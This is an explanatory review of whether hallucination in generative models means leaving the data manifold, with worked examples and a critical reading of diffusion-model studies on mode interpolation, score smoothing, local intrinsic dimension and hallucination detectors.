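# Hallucination as leaving the data manifold: the claim, its rivals and the evidence

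## What hallucination and the data manifold mean

A generative model is a program that learns from many examples, such as photographs or web pages, and produces new items of the same kind. Some of its output looks right but is wrong, and researchers call this hallucination. According to one explanation, a model hallucinates when its output leaves the data manifold, the thin region within the space of all possible outputs where real data lie.

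This explanation fits some errors more easily than others. An image model asked for a portrait may return a person with seven fingers on one hand. Hardly any photographs look like that, so it seems natural to say that the picture has left the region where real photographs lie. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false (the capital is Canberra), but it is ordinary text. It is grammatical, and people write it in earnest because the mistake is common. Anyone who thinks this sentence has also left the region of real text needs to explain in what sense it has, and much of the disagreement on the subject comes from people using different senses.

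### Factual, faithfulness and structural errors

For both text and images, a hallucination can be defined as a fluent or realistic output that is false, impossible or unfaithful to its input.

A factual error contradicts facts about the world, as when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell invented.

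A faithfulness error contradicts the input or source that the output should have followed. In one of the survey's examples, a passage puts the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary moves it to the "mountain ranges" of central Africa. In another, a user asks the model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but it is still an error because the user wanted a translation.

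An image contains a structural error when it breaks the rules its subject obeys, for example by showing a hand with seven fingers. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, point out that this kind of failure has no formal definition, so researchers depend on people to judge images by eye.

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" inconsistently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any detail that the source document does not support, even a true one. When people began asking language models general questions without a source document, it came to mean a fluent falsehood. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*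 (2022) keeps the older usage, treating faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and reserving "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods.

Liu and colleagues give an example where the two usages conflict. A model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count that as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might count it as correct. Liu and colleagues want every study to state what it checks outputs against, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without this information, it's hard to know what a claim like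 "40% fewer hallucinations" means.

### Photographs among all possible pixel grids

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers. If each number is a coordinate, the image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which contains every possible image of that size. Almost all of these images are coloured static. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) imagine choosing the numbers at random until a person accepts the result as a natural image, and conclude that for practical purposes this would never happen. Photographs are also connected to one another, because slightly brightening or deforming one produces another photograph.

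According to the manifold hypothesis, which combines these two observations, real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. This surface is called the data manifold. (In mathematics, a manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the two-dimensional surface of the Earth does in three-dimensional space.) Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated that the photographs in ImageNet, a standard research collection, vary in only 26 to 43 independent ways, although they too call the hypothesis controversial.

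"Off the manifold", "outside the support" and "low density" mean different things, though papers on hallucination often treat them as the same. To see the differences, suppose the data are points in a plane, all lying on a circle of radius 1. Most of the points are close together near the top, a few are spread along the sides, and a short arc at the bottom is empty.

The data distribution is the probability distribution assumed to have produced the training examples. Its density at a point measures how concentrated the probability is there. On a circle, this means probability per unit of length along the curve, because a curve has no area over which to define the usual density. The support is the smallest closed set that holds all the probability. In this case, it is the circle without the empty arc, whereas the data manifold is the whole circle. For text, which consists of discrete symbols,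 the support is the set of texts with nonzero probability.

Now consider three places where an output might land:

- A point on the side of the circle has low density, but it is in the support and on the manifold. A genuine but very unusual photograph is like this.
- A point in the middle of the empty arc is on the circle and outside the support.
- A point directly above the top of the circle, 1.01 from the centre, is off the manifold and outside the support, even though it is only 0.01 away from the most crowded part of the data.

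The empty arc belongs to the manifold only if we read "on or near a surface" loosely. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues take the hypothesis literally for most of their survey, so the data fill the manifold and an empty stretch would not belong to it. Adding even the faintest Gaussian noise (random error that follows a bell curve) to every data point makes the support the entire plane. The point above the circle is then no longer outside the support and merely has low density.

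This is why Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, define hallucination with a threshold. They count an output x as a hallucination when q(x) < ε, where q is the data distribution and ε is zero or vanishingly small. *RODS* (2025), a paper on detecting such images, puts the same idea in words, describing the model as sampling from outside the true distribution of the training data. *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* (2025) instead uses the data manifold, defining an artifact as the difference between an output and its projection onto that manifold. In the toy case, the point above the circle has an artifact of length 0.01. On the loose reading, the point in the empty arc has no artifact, but it is a hallucination by the definition of Aithal and colleagues.

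The hand with seven fingers is also less clear-cut than it looks. Some people are born with extra fingers, so such a hand has very low density in the distribution of all photographs, but it is outside the support of a collection that contains only five-fingered hands. It also resembles real photographs in most respects, since the skin, the lighting and each finger can be perfect. Sobieski and colleagues describe structural hallucinations as samples that match the statistics of the training data but break its structural rules, which sounds like the opposite of the *RODS* description. The two descriptions can both be right if the matching statistics are mostly local and don't include the number of fingers.

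The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of a point is the number of independent directions in which the data vary around it. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cartoon of handwritten digits, in which 1s differ only in tilt and so have an LID of one, while 8s can also differ in their proportions and have an LID of two. On the toy circle, every point has an LID of one. Kamkari and colleagues stress that a point's LID is always relative to a surface. An image can therefore have one LID on the data manifold and another on the surface formed by a model's possible outputs. If a model trained on the circle produces points that fill a thin ring, its outputs vary in two directions, while the data vary in one.

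### Sample and distribution, marginal and conditional

A hallucination can't be defined as anything absent from the training data, though people often describe it that way. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generative modelling as approximating an unknown distribution from a finite set of examples. A photograph taken tomorrow is not among those examples, but it is still a perfectly good photograph. Conversely, Kalai and colleagues note that a model that only copied texts from an error-free training set would make no errors but would fail at generative modelling. With artificial data, a researcher writes the rules and knows exactly what is in the distribution's support. Nobody can inspect the distribution of real photographs or text, so any statement about its support is an inference from a sample.

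The distribution in question can also be marginal or conditional. The marginal distribution covers all text, or all images, whatever the prompt. The conditional distribution covers only the outputs that fit a particular prompt. Kalai and colleagues observe that any distribution over text determines a distribution of continuations for each opening that occurs in it. Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" occurs 1,000 times in a body of text, followed by "Canberra" 940 times, "Sydney" 40 times and something else 20 times. "Sydney" then has a conditional probability of 4%, which is much lower than Canberra's 94% but well above zero.

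If an editor now removes every false statement from that body of text, the probability of "Sydney" drops to zero and the sentence falls outside the support, though its wording hasn't changed. Kalai and colleagues use a similar idealisation, dividing all plausible texts into valid ones and errors and assuming that the training data contain no errors. Every error is therefore outside the support by assumption, so calling an error "off-support" there is accurate but does not explain why a model produces it.

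An image can even more easily belong to one of the two distributions and not the other. A flawless picture of a cat fits the marginal distribution but is the wrong answer to a request for a dog. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) cites a more serious case, in which a model generated one type of brain scan (T1 MRI) from another (FLAIR MRI) and added tumours that were not in the original scans. Such a scan can be entirely realistic and still be unfaithful to the patient's data.

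The related term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) usually describes inputs. An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data, such as an X-ray of a dog given to a system trained on human X-rays. The output might still be correct, and even a very familiar question can get a false answer.

### How the models generate

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. In training, the developers add Gaussian noise to real images, a little at a time, until only static is left, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise. That estimate also gives the score function, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the density. The score can be pictured as an arrow at every point, in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains it with a bell curve of mean μ and standard deviation σ, whose score is −(x − μ)/σ².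 With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the score is −2 at x = 2 and +2 at x = −2, so both arrows point towards the middle. To make an image, the program starts from static, takes a small step along the arrow, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this many times while the noise level falls. Clean images lie on a thin surface, and off that surface the density is zero and the arrows don't exist. As Lai and colleagues explain, adding noise spreads the probability over the whole space, so that there is an arrow everywhere. But the network only approximates the arrows, and a path that follows slightly wrong ones can end where there are no data. One such failure is mode interpolation, in which a model generates samples between two separate clusters of training data.

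A typical language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It relies on the rule that the probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the network to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. To generate text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.94 and "Sydney" 0.04 after "The capital of Australia is", about one run in 25 will falsely name Sydney, and no step in the process checks the sentence against a source of facts.

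The division of labour between the two methods is only a rule of thumb, since diffusion also works on text. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that the first commercial diffusion language models were coming out at the time.

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. Calibration doesn't make any single answer true. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and it is the only way to avoid a false answer without having the right one.

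### Resemblance and correctness

Whether an output resembles the data and whether it is correct are separate questions, and each combination of answers has an example.

| | Resembles the data | Does not resemble the data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "A teaspoon of water from Canberra's lake contains fewer pianos than the word 'Canberra' has vowels." |
| Not correct | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | A realistic image of a hand with seven fingers |

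The sentence about the teaspoon is true (no pianos, three vowels), and probably nobody had written it before. But its grammar is ordinary, so whether it counts as unlike the data depends on what one measures.

The cells with Sydney and the teaspoon would be empty if leaving the manifold were the same thing as being wrong. Sydney is the harder case for the off-manifold account. Its defender can reasonably reply that the answer should be compared with answers that fit the question, and that "Sydney" is out of place among those. But "resembles the data" then means something close to "is the kind of answer a well-informed person would give", so the definition already includes much of the distinction between true and false. The table also leaves out faithfulness. "The capital of France is Paris" would go in the same cell as Canberra, even when the user had asked for a Spanish translation.

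Researchers who build hallucination detectors test the link between resemblance and correctness in practice. A detector gives each output a score, and the usual measure of its quality is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated output above a random correct one. Suppose two hallucinated outputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucination with 0.9 outranks all three correct outputs and the one with 0.6 outranks two, so the AUROC is five out of six pairs, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't determine how many false alarms a user would get at a particular cut-off.

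The main explanations of hallucination differ over where the error comes from. For images, Aithal and colleagues argue that diffusion models blend neighbouring clusters of training data and so produce objects that no real image contains. Sobieski and colleagues attribute malformed images to extra directions of variation in the model's own outputs, such as a number of fingers that is free to change. The off-manifold account, when extended to text, treats a false answer as lying outside the region of answers that fit the prompt. Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a statistical account in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, arguing that a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at a certain rate about arbitrary facts that its training data do not settle, even if those data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues give a guessing account, in which hallucination persists after further training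 because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. For images generated from an input, *Hallucinations in medical devices* traces one source of error to the task itself. Some invention is to be expected when the input does not contain enough information to determine the output, as when a model has to produce a CT scan from a PET scan.

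## Image models that generate between clusters of training data

The strongest evidence for the off-manifold account comes from small experiments with diffusion models, where researchers define the data distribution themselves and can check every sample against it. In the best-known set, Aithal and colleagues found that their models kept producing samples where the data distribution has practically no probability, and traced these samples to a specific fault in the learned score function. Several later papers have tried to repair the fault, which also tests the explanation. Nearly all the hallucinations in this work are structural errors, such as a repeated shape or a sixth finger.

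### Samples in the gap

Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as a sample whose density is below a threshold ε. Mode interpolation is one way to produce such a sample. If two points x and y both have density of at least ε, a model interpolates when it generates a point on the straight line between them, θx + (1 − θ)y with θ between 0 and 1, whose density is below ε.

Their simplest experiment used single numbers in place of images. The data came from three bell curves of equal weight, with means of 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points and generated 100 million samples. At 1.5, ten standard deviations from the nearest means, the true density is about 10⁻²¹. They counted a sample as a hallucination if it was more than about six standard deviations from every mean. The true distribution would produce about 0.2 of these in 100 million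 draws, on average. The model produced them routinely, mostly near the edges of the clusters and less often towards the middle of a gap. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, counted 250 in-between samples among 100,000 from a similar model.

In experiments by Aithal and colleagues, more training data, more denoising steps and wider gaps between clusters reduced the rate. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between the second and third clusters than between the first and second.

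They then arranged 25 clusters in a square grid on a plane and trained the model on 100,000 points. The stray samples formed faint lines between neighbouring clusters. To check that these lines depended on distance, they rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that clusters at the same height were no longer nearest neighbours. Samples no longer appeared along the horizontal lines between clusters. The model was producing stray samples between nearest neighbours rather than at random.

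### How a smooth score strands a sample

The true score changes abruptly in the middle of a gap. With clusters at 1 and 2, it jumps from about −189 at x = 1.49, a strong push towards 1, to about +189 at x = 1.51, an equally strong push towards 2. Neural networks have trouble fitting a jump like that, and few training points fall in the gap once the noise is low, so errors there add little to the training loss. Aithal and colleagues plotted the learned score beside the true one and found the learned one much smoother between the clusters, particularly in the last 20 or so denoising steps.

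Suppose a network replaces the jump with a straight ramp from the correct value of −120 at x = 1.3 to the correct value of +120 at x = 1.7. At x = 1.49 the ramp gives a score of −6, about a thirtieth of the true strength. A sample at that point late in the process drifts slowly towards 1, and the steps can end before it arrives.

The paper's most convincing evidence is a control experiment. Aithal and colleagues knew the formula for their Gaussian mixtures, so they could calculate the true score exactly. When they ran the same denoising process with the true score instead of the network's estimate, no interpolated samples appeared. This rules out the denoising process as the cause and leaves the network's approximation of the score. The same control can't be run on photographs, because nobody knows the formula for their distribution. Aithal and colleagues also found the same smoothing in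 a second type of diffusion model, although it produced fewer interpolated samples.

### From shapes to hands

The next dataset, Simple Shapes, contains 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white images, each divided into three columns. The first column can contain only a triangle, the second only a square and the third only a pentagon, each with a probability of one half, so no image contains the same shape twice. After training on 5,000 of these images, the model of Aithal and colleagues repeated a shape in about 5% of the images it generated.

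Averaging the pixels of a picture that has a square near the top with those of one that has a square near the bottom would give two grey squares, but the model drew two complete white ones. Aithal and colleagues therefore argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation, not in the pixels. They plotted the activations at the network's narrowest layer using t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional data onto two dimensions. The images with two squares appeared between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom.

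This is weaker evidence than the experiment with numbers. Distances on a t-SNE map are unreliable, and the paper defines mode interpolation in the space of outputs, not internal representations. It also isn't obvious why interpolating between two images that each contain one square should produce an image with two. A plausible reading is that the model fills both of two possible positions, which would be more a failure to select one than an average of them.

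For the hands experiment, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs from a collection covering 190 people, all against a plain white background. Every hand in the collection has five fingers. The model still drew hands with six to eight fingers, and others with fingers missing. It had seen only clear, complete hands, so an older explanation, that hands in web photographs are often small or partly hidden, can't fully account for these errors. But the case for mode interpolation as the cause rests on an analogy between the extra fingers and the extra square.

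More denoising steps reduced interpolation in the toy data, so changing the number of steps is one way to test the analogy. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models on toy shapes and on 5,050 photographs of five-fingered hands, then used automatic counters to find images with the wrong number of shapes or fingers. With a common fast sampling method, going from 25 steps to 100 cut the error rate on toy shapes from 3.5% to 2.3%, but the rate of wrong finger counts on hands rose from 13.0% to 14.6%.

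The rise is partly an effect of how Fu and colleagues calculate the rate. They set aside blurred or badly deformed hands before counting fingers, then divide the wrong counts by all the images generated. Extra steps reduced the unusable hands from 18.1% to 10.6%, so there were more hands to count. Among the countable hands, the share with a wrong count barely changed, going from 15.8% to 16.3%, although extra steps had helped with toy shapes. A slower, randomised method with 1,000 steps did better on everything, with 10.8% wrong finger counts. These results suggest that wrong finger counts depend on more than running out of steps in a gap, but they don't refute the smoothing explanation, because a sampler can only follow the score it has.

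### Catching the error during sampling

At each denoising step, a diffusion model in effect predicts the finished image. If a sample is heading into a cluster, the predictions settle down. Aithal and colleagues reasoned that the predictions should keep changing if a sample is stuck in a gap between clusters, and they built a detector based on this idea. It computes the variance of the predictions over a window of steps, and the user discards samples whose variance exceeds a threshold.

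| Data | Hallucinations caught | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

For the hands, the researchers labelled about 130 generated images themselves, including 88 with five fingers and 40 with extra or missing ones. The detector caught about 32 of the 40 bad hands and threw away about 17 of the 88 good ones. With so few images, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 65% to 90%. According to the paper, the detector depends on choosing the right window of steps, which differs a lot between datasets. The window was the last 15 steps for the number experiment and an early stretch, from step 850 down to step 700 of 1,000, for Simple Shapes.

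The filter helped when a model was trained on its own output for several generations, a process in which stray samples become training data and multiply. On the grid, the clusters had almost merged into one by the 20th generation. Filtering each generation's output by variance slowed this more than discarding samples at random did.

An independent test of the variance filter was much less favourable. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) tried the filter on two shape datasets and on hands, after searching for its best settings. Discarding the 10% of samples with the highest variance removed 12% and 18% of the hallucinations on the shape datasets and 9% on hands. Discarding 10% at random would remove 10% on average, so the filter did no better than chance on hands. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because Triaridis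 and colleagues used 25 denoising steps for hands where Aithal and colleagues used 500, and the original filter rejected a much larger share of samples, about 49 of 128 labelled images. The filter again worked well on the grid of clusters, where discarding 5% of samples removed up to 71% of the hallucinations, so it seems to be reliable where the theory is exact and much less so on photographs.

*RODS* looks for the same instability in space instead of time. At each step it checks how abruptly the strength of the score changes at nearby points. If the change is too abrupt, it uses the score at a more extreme neighbouring point, which is meant to guard against a misleading direction. On 900 generated hands, with a very sensitive threshold, it flagged 165 of the 169 that people had labelled as malformed, but this result is hard to judge without the number of false alarms. For faces, the paper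 describes a threshold with a false-positive rate just under 20%. The method caught 29 of the 40 malformed faces in a set of 1,080, and a rate like that would mean around 200 false alarms in the same set.

False alarms matter less if the correction is harmless, and the paper found no good images that the correction made visibly worse. The correction reduced the share of malformed hands from 19.4% to 14.3%, fixing 26.3% of them. But running the ordinary sampler for 200 steps instead of 40 also reduced the share, to 16.9%, so more computation alone could achieve roughly half of the improvement.

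Other researchers have taken up the definition and the variance score despite these problems. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) adopts both for generating video.

### The lower bound on off-manifold density

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tried to turn the smoothing explanation into a theorem. For a point x away from the data, they prove that the model's density p(x) satisfies

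p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2) > 0

Here δ is the distance from x to the nearest point of the data's support. C is the lowest density the model gives to any point of the support. S is the largest size of the learned score in a neighbourhood of the support. L is the Lipschitz constant of the score, the fastest rate at which the score can change from one point to another. In the worked example with clusters at 1 and 2, the true score changes at a rate of 39,600 per unit of distance at x = 1.5, and the smooth ramp at a rate of 600.

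The proof follows the straight line from the nearest point of the support to x, a distance δ. The score is the slope of the log density, so if the slope stayed constant, the log density would fall by at most Sδ. The slope can also steepen at a rate of at most L, which can lower the log density by up to another Lδ²/2. Taking exponentials gives the bound. Bhosale and colleagues conclude that a smooth score, with a low L, forces some probability off the manifold.

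With δ = 0.1, S = 10 and L = 100, the lower bound on the density at x is 0.22 C. If a sharper score raises L to 10,000, the bound drops to about 7 × 10⁻²³ C, but the density itself may not fall, because it can be far above the bound. Proving that sharper scores reduce hallucinations would require an upper bound on the density.

The paper also defines S as the largest size of the score in the whole neighbourhood, including every point on the walk to x, which makes the term with L unnecessary. The log density can't fall by more than Sδ in total, however quickly the slope changes. In the example, the lower bound is exp(−1) C, or 0.37 C, for both values of L. The proof needs only the score on the support itself. If S is defined that way, the theorem is sound and the term with L is needed, but the theorem still gives only a lower bound on the density.

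The density is guaranteed to be above zero because these models add Gaussian noise while sampling, which can in principle land anywhere, and not because of smoothing. The bound also doesn't depend on a gap between clusters. It would apply equally to a single cluster, and to a point that differs from a perfect photograph by an invisible amount of static. It does show that a model with a moderate score and a moderate rate of change can't give nearby off-manifold points negligible density, which fits the earlier finding that stray samples become rarer as the distance grows.

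### Experiments that sharpen the score

The experimental evidence is stronger than the theorem. Using a mixture of three bell curves, Bhosale and colleagues deliberately made the learned score smoother, either by penalising large weights in the network or by giving it less training data. Each change produced more samples in the gaps between the curves. Together with the true-score control, this is solid evidence that smoothing the score causes these samples in mixtures of bell curves.

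For hands, the researchers report that error in the score correlates with the number of hallucinations and accounts for 44% of the variation in it (R² = 0.44). Nobody knows the true score for hands, so the researchers added noise to an image and treated that noise as the correct answer. But the true score at a noisy image is an average over all the clean images that could have produced it, so part of the measured error reflects how hard an image is to recover from noise. A malformed hand might be harder to recover for many reasons.

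Their remedy, called variance-guided score modulation, adds a penalty during training when the score changes too slowly. Computing the rate of change directly would take too much computation for images, so the method uses the variance that the network predicts for each pixel and treats a small variance as a sign that the score changes quickly. The abstract reports reductions in hallucination of up to about 25 percentage points. The largest was on the shapes dataset, from 29.5% of images to 3.0%. On hands, the rate fell from 23.3% to 5.2% for a model that works directly on pixels, but only from 19.7% to 16.5% for one that works on compressed images.

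Another comparison in the same paper gives the pixel model's starting rate on hands as 11.0% instead of 23.3%, and each rate for images comes from only 600 samples. The starting rate on shapes is several times the 5% that Aithal and colleagues reported, though the newer paper also counts missing and misplaced shapes. On the grid of 25 clusters, where the explanation fits best, the rate fell only from 1.18% to 1.08%. The measured score error also barely changed there, so the small gain is at least consistent with the mechanism.

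Bhosale and colleagues also introduced a dataset of chessboards, in which a program can check whether a generated position breaks the rules, for example by having two white kings. Among the pixel model's boards, 71% broke the rules before the change in training and 56% after it. Changing the number of denoising steps between 50 and 250 made no consistent difference, which matches the finger-count results but not the toy-cluster results.

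Chandran and colleagues sharpened the score without retraining by subtracting a multiple of its second derivative during sampling, which exaggerates the bends on either side of a gap. In-between samples fell from 250 to 28 per 100,000 on a dataset of numbers, and from 1,627 to 365 on a two-dimensional dataset. In 1,000 shape images, the share with repeated shapes fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share that were blank and noisy rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, and the share of good images stayed at 92%. Blank, noisy images are outside the support, as are images with two squares, so sharpening moved samples out of the gap without bringing more of them to the data.

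### Dynamic guidance and the loss of variety

Sharpening the score may also prevent a model from generating good samples that lie between clusters. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) argues that diffusion models can produce new data because of the smoothing that sharpening reduces. Triaridis and colleagues give the example of hands. A hand with a skin tone between two others is still a good hand, but a hand with fingers between two positions may not be. They therefore try to sharpen the score only in the directions that cause errors.

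Dynamic guidance uses a classifier that can recognise categories in noisy images. At each step, the classifier identifies the category that the unfinished image most resembles, and the sampler adds a push towards that category. The target can therefore change as the image develops, whereas ordinary classifier guidance fixes it at the start and may have to move an image far from where its initial noise was leading.

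The method removed 74% and 73% of hallucinations on two shape datasets and 45% on hands, where people labelled 1,000 images for each method. Ordinary guidance removed 11% on the first shape dataset, slightly increased errors on the second and removed 18% on hands. The hand images had only four categories, which combined left or right with palm or back. Some of the errors were clearly mixtures of these categories, such as a hand with a thumb on each side, which is some of the best evidence that interpolation occurs in photographs. Others, such as a hand with five fingers and no thumb, were not mixtures of the four, but the method reduced those too. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, 18 people judged that 52.7% of ordinary images and 45.3% of guided ones contained a hallucination.

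Bhosale and colleagues object that dynamic guidance leads to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only part of the variety in its training data. They cite its precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.23 on ImageNet. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region estimated for real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region estimated for generated ones. Their own method reached a recall of 0.51.

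The comparison is unfair because the two methods started from different models. Triaridis and colleagues report a recall of 0.26 both without guidance and at the best guidance strength, and 0.23 at double that strength. A second measure of recall fell more, from 0.61 to 0.52, and they say that some categories become over-represented. Variety does fall, but the quoted figure of 0.23 mostly reflects the starting model.

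### What the definition assumes

If a hallucination is defined as a sample with q(x) < ε, then no experiment could show that hallucinations lie within the support. A realistic medical scan with an invented tumour may have ordinary density, and if so, it doesn't count as a hallucination under this definition. The empirical claims are that smoothing sends samples into gaps between clusters, and that those samples are the ones people would call wrong.

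The claim about smoothing is well established for mixtures of bell curves and has reasonable support for images. Several methods designed to sharpen the score reduce structural errors in images, but none eliminates them, and some may work for other reasons.

The match with human judgement is harder to test because nobody can compute q for a photograph of a hand. Aithal and colleagues labelled generated hands by counting fingers. A five-fingered hand counts as good even if it belongs to none of the 190 people in the collection and has unusual skin or proportions, and a six-fingered hand counts as bad. This is a sensible way to label hands, but it applies a rule about anatomy and doesn't measure density. For *RODS*, members of the researchers' laboratory judged faces by common sense and visual plausibility.

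Measures of overall resemblance don't reproduce these labels either. Researchers often use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that another network extracts from generated and real images. Lower values mean a closer match. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, extra steps improved the FID from 29.9 to 25.2, but wrong finger counts became slightly more common. When they trained a model to draw an outline of the hand together with the photograph, wrong counts fell at every setting, but the FID got worse. FID may be too crude a measure of distance from the data distribution, in which case the off-manifold account needs a better measure that matches people's judgments of hands.

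People born with extra fingers are also a problem for the threshold. Fu and colleagues describe counting errors as conflicts with real-world knowledge, but their formal test compares an image with the counts in the training set. Suppose a much larger training set included every kind of hand, and one in 1,000 had six fingers. A perfect generator would then occasionally draw a six-fingered hand. A model that drew them in 10% of its images would be drawing them far too often, but no density threshold could separate the surplus six-fingered hands from the legitimate ones.

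## Other explanations of malformed images

Mode interpolation is a good explanation for stray samples in mixtures of bell curves, but a less convincing one for a model that draws two complete squares, or for finger counts that stay wrong when the sampler takes more steps. Some researchers instead blame extra dimensions in the model's outputs, and others blame networks that generate each part of an image almost independently of the rest. There is also evidence that a diffusion model can follow a badly wrong score and still produce samples on the data manifold.

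### Extra dimensions in the model's outputs

With a deterministic sampler, a diffusion model turns each starting pattern of noise into exactly one image. Sobieski and colleagues call the set of images that a model can produce the model-induced manifold. Every output is on this manifold by definition, including malformed ones. The model-induced manifold only approximates the data manifold, so an image of a six-fingered hand can be on the model-induced manifold but off the data manifold.

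One proposed explanation is that malformed images appear where the model-induced manifold has gained dimensions, as when a model trained on a one-dimensional circle produces a thin two-dimensional ring. For hands, the extra dimension might be a direction in which a sixth finger gradually appears.

Their first evidence concerns how sensitive an image is to its starting noise. They change the noise slightly at random, run the sampler again, repeat this 32 times and measure the variance of the resulting images. They call this variance local manifold instability (LMI). For small changes of size β,

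LMI ≈ β²(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_d²)

Here d is the output's LID on the model-induced manifold, and σᵢ is the factor by which the sampler stretches a small change in the i-th direction. Suppose an image has two directions, with factors of 3 and 2. Its LMI is then 13β². Adding a third direction with a factor of 2 would raise this to 17β². Stretching the first direction by 3.6 instead of 3 would cause about the same increase, but might only mean that the hand's pose changes more quickly. Because LMI is about the same in both cases, the researchers also estimated d directly.

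To do this, they add a little noise to a finished image and measure the network's error in predicting that noise. The network can predict noise that pushes the image off the surface, but not noise that moves it along the surface, because the result is another plausible image. Each direction along the surface adds 1 to the expected squared error, so for very small noise the total error equals the LID, which would be 1 for the circle and 2 for the ring.

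Sobieski and colleagues compared these measures with the trajectory-variance filter of Aithal and colleagues on 128 generated hands labelled by one annotator. LMI did slightly better than the variance filter. LID did clearly better than both, with higher values for malformed hands. But Sobieski and colleagues used the same 128 images to choose the best noise level for LID and the best time window for the variance filter, so both methods would probably do worse on new images.

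Inflated LID has so far been a good warning sign only for hands, with much weaker results on other images. The LID filter had an AUROC of 0.57 on animal faces, 0.60 on human faces, 0.66 on handwritten digits and 0.61 on Simple Shapes. The variance filter scored between 0.53 and 0.60, and LMI beat LID on animal faces and digits. On Simple Shapes, LID worked best at step 370 of 1,000, far from the nearly noise-free images that the theory assumes.

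### Intrinsic Quenching

Sobieski and colleagues then tried to lower the LID while the model was generating images. Their method, Intrinsic Quenching, acts during only part of the denoising process, near the end for hands. At each of these steps, it calculates which changes to the unfinished image would reduce the estimated LID and nudges the image in that direction. It skips images whose estimates are already low, which for hands means roughly the lowest 40%.

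| Data | Hallucinations with ordinary sampling | With Intrinsic Quenching |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3% | 9.0% |
| Human faces | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Animal faces | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 37.3% | 10.2% |
| Simple Shapes | 25.8% | 9.4% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 20.2% | 8.9% |

The improvement on hands is far larger than chance could explain, with 95% confidence intervals of 24.1% to 35.1% before the correction and 6.1% to 13.1% after it. The intervals for animal faces overlap. In the same test, the best version of *RODS* reached only 25.8% on hands, and dynamic guidance did not help, although it did in the tests by Triaridis and colleagues.

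Two machine learning researchers judged the images without seeing the names of the methods. But each method's images appeared in the same position on every screen, so a judge could have learned which position usually held the best hand. The correction also slows generation. On brain scans, it raised the time for a batch of eight from 11.5 seconds to 49.8.

The scans came from a test of low-dose CT, in which a model reconstructs an image from limited X-ray data. Sobieski and colleagues trained a separate network to detect brain haemorrhages and ran it on the reconstructions. The detector's average precision was 0.27 with ordinary sampling and 0.31 with Intrinsic Quenching, compared with 0.38 on the real scans. Dynamic guidance also reached 0.31, but it needed a classifier trained on haemorrhage labels.

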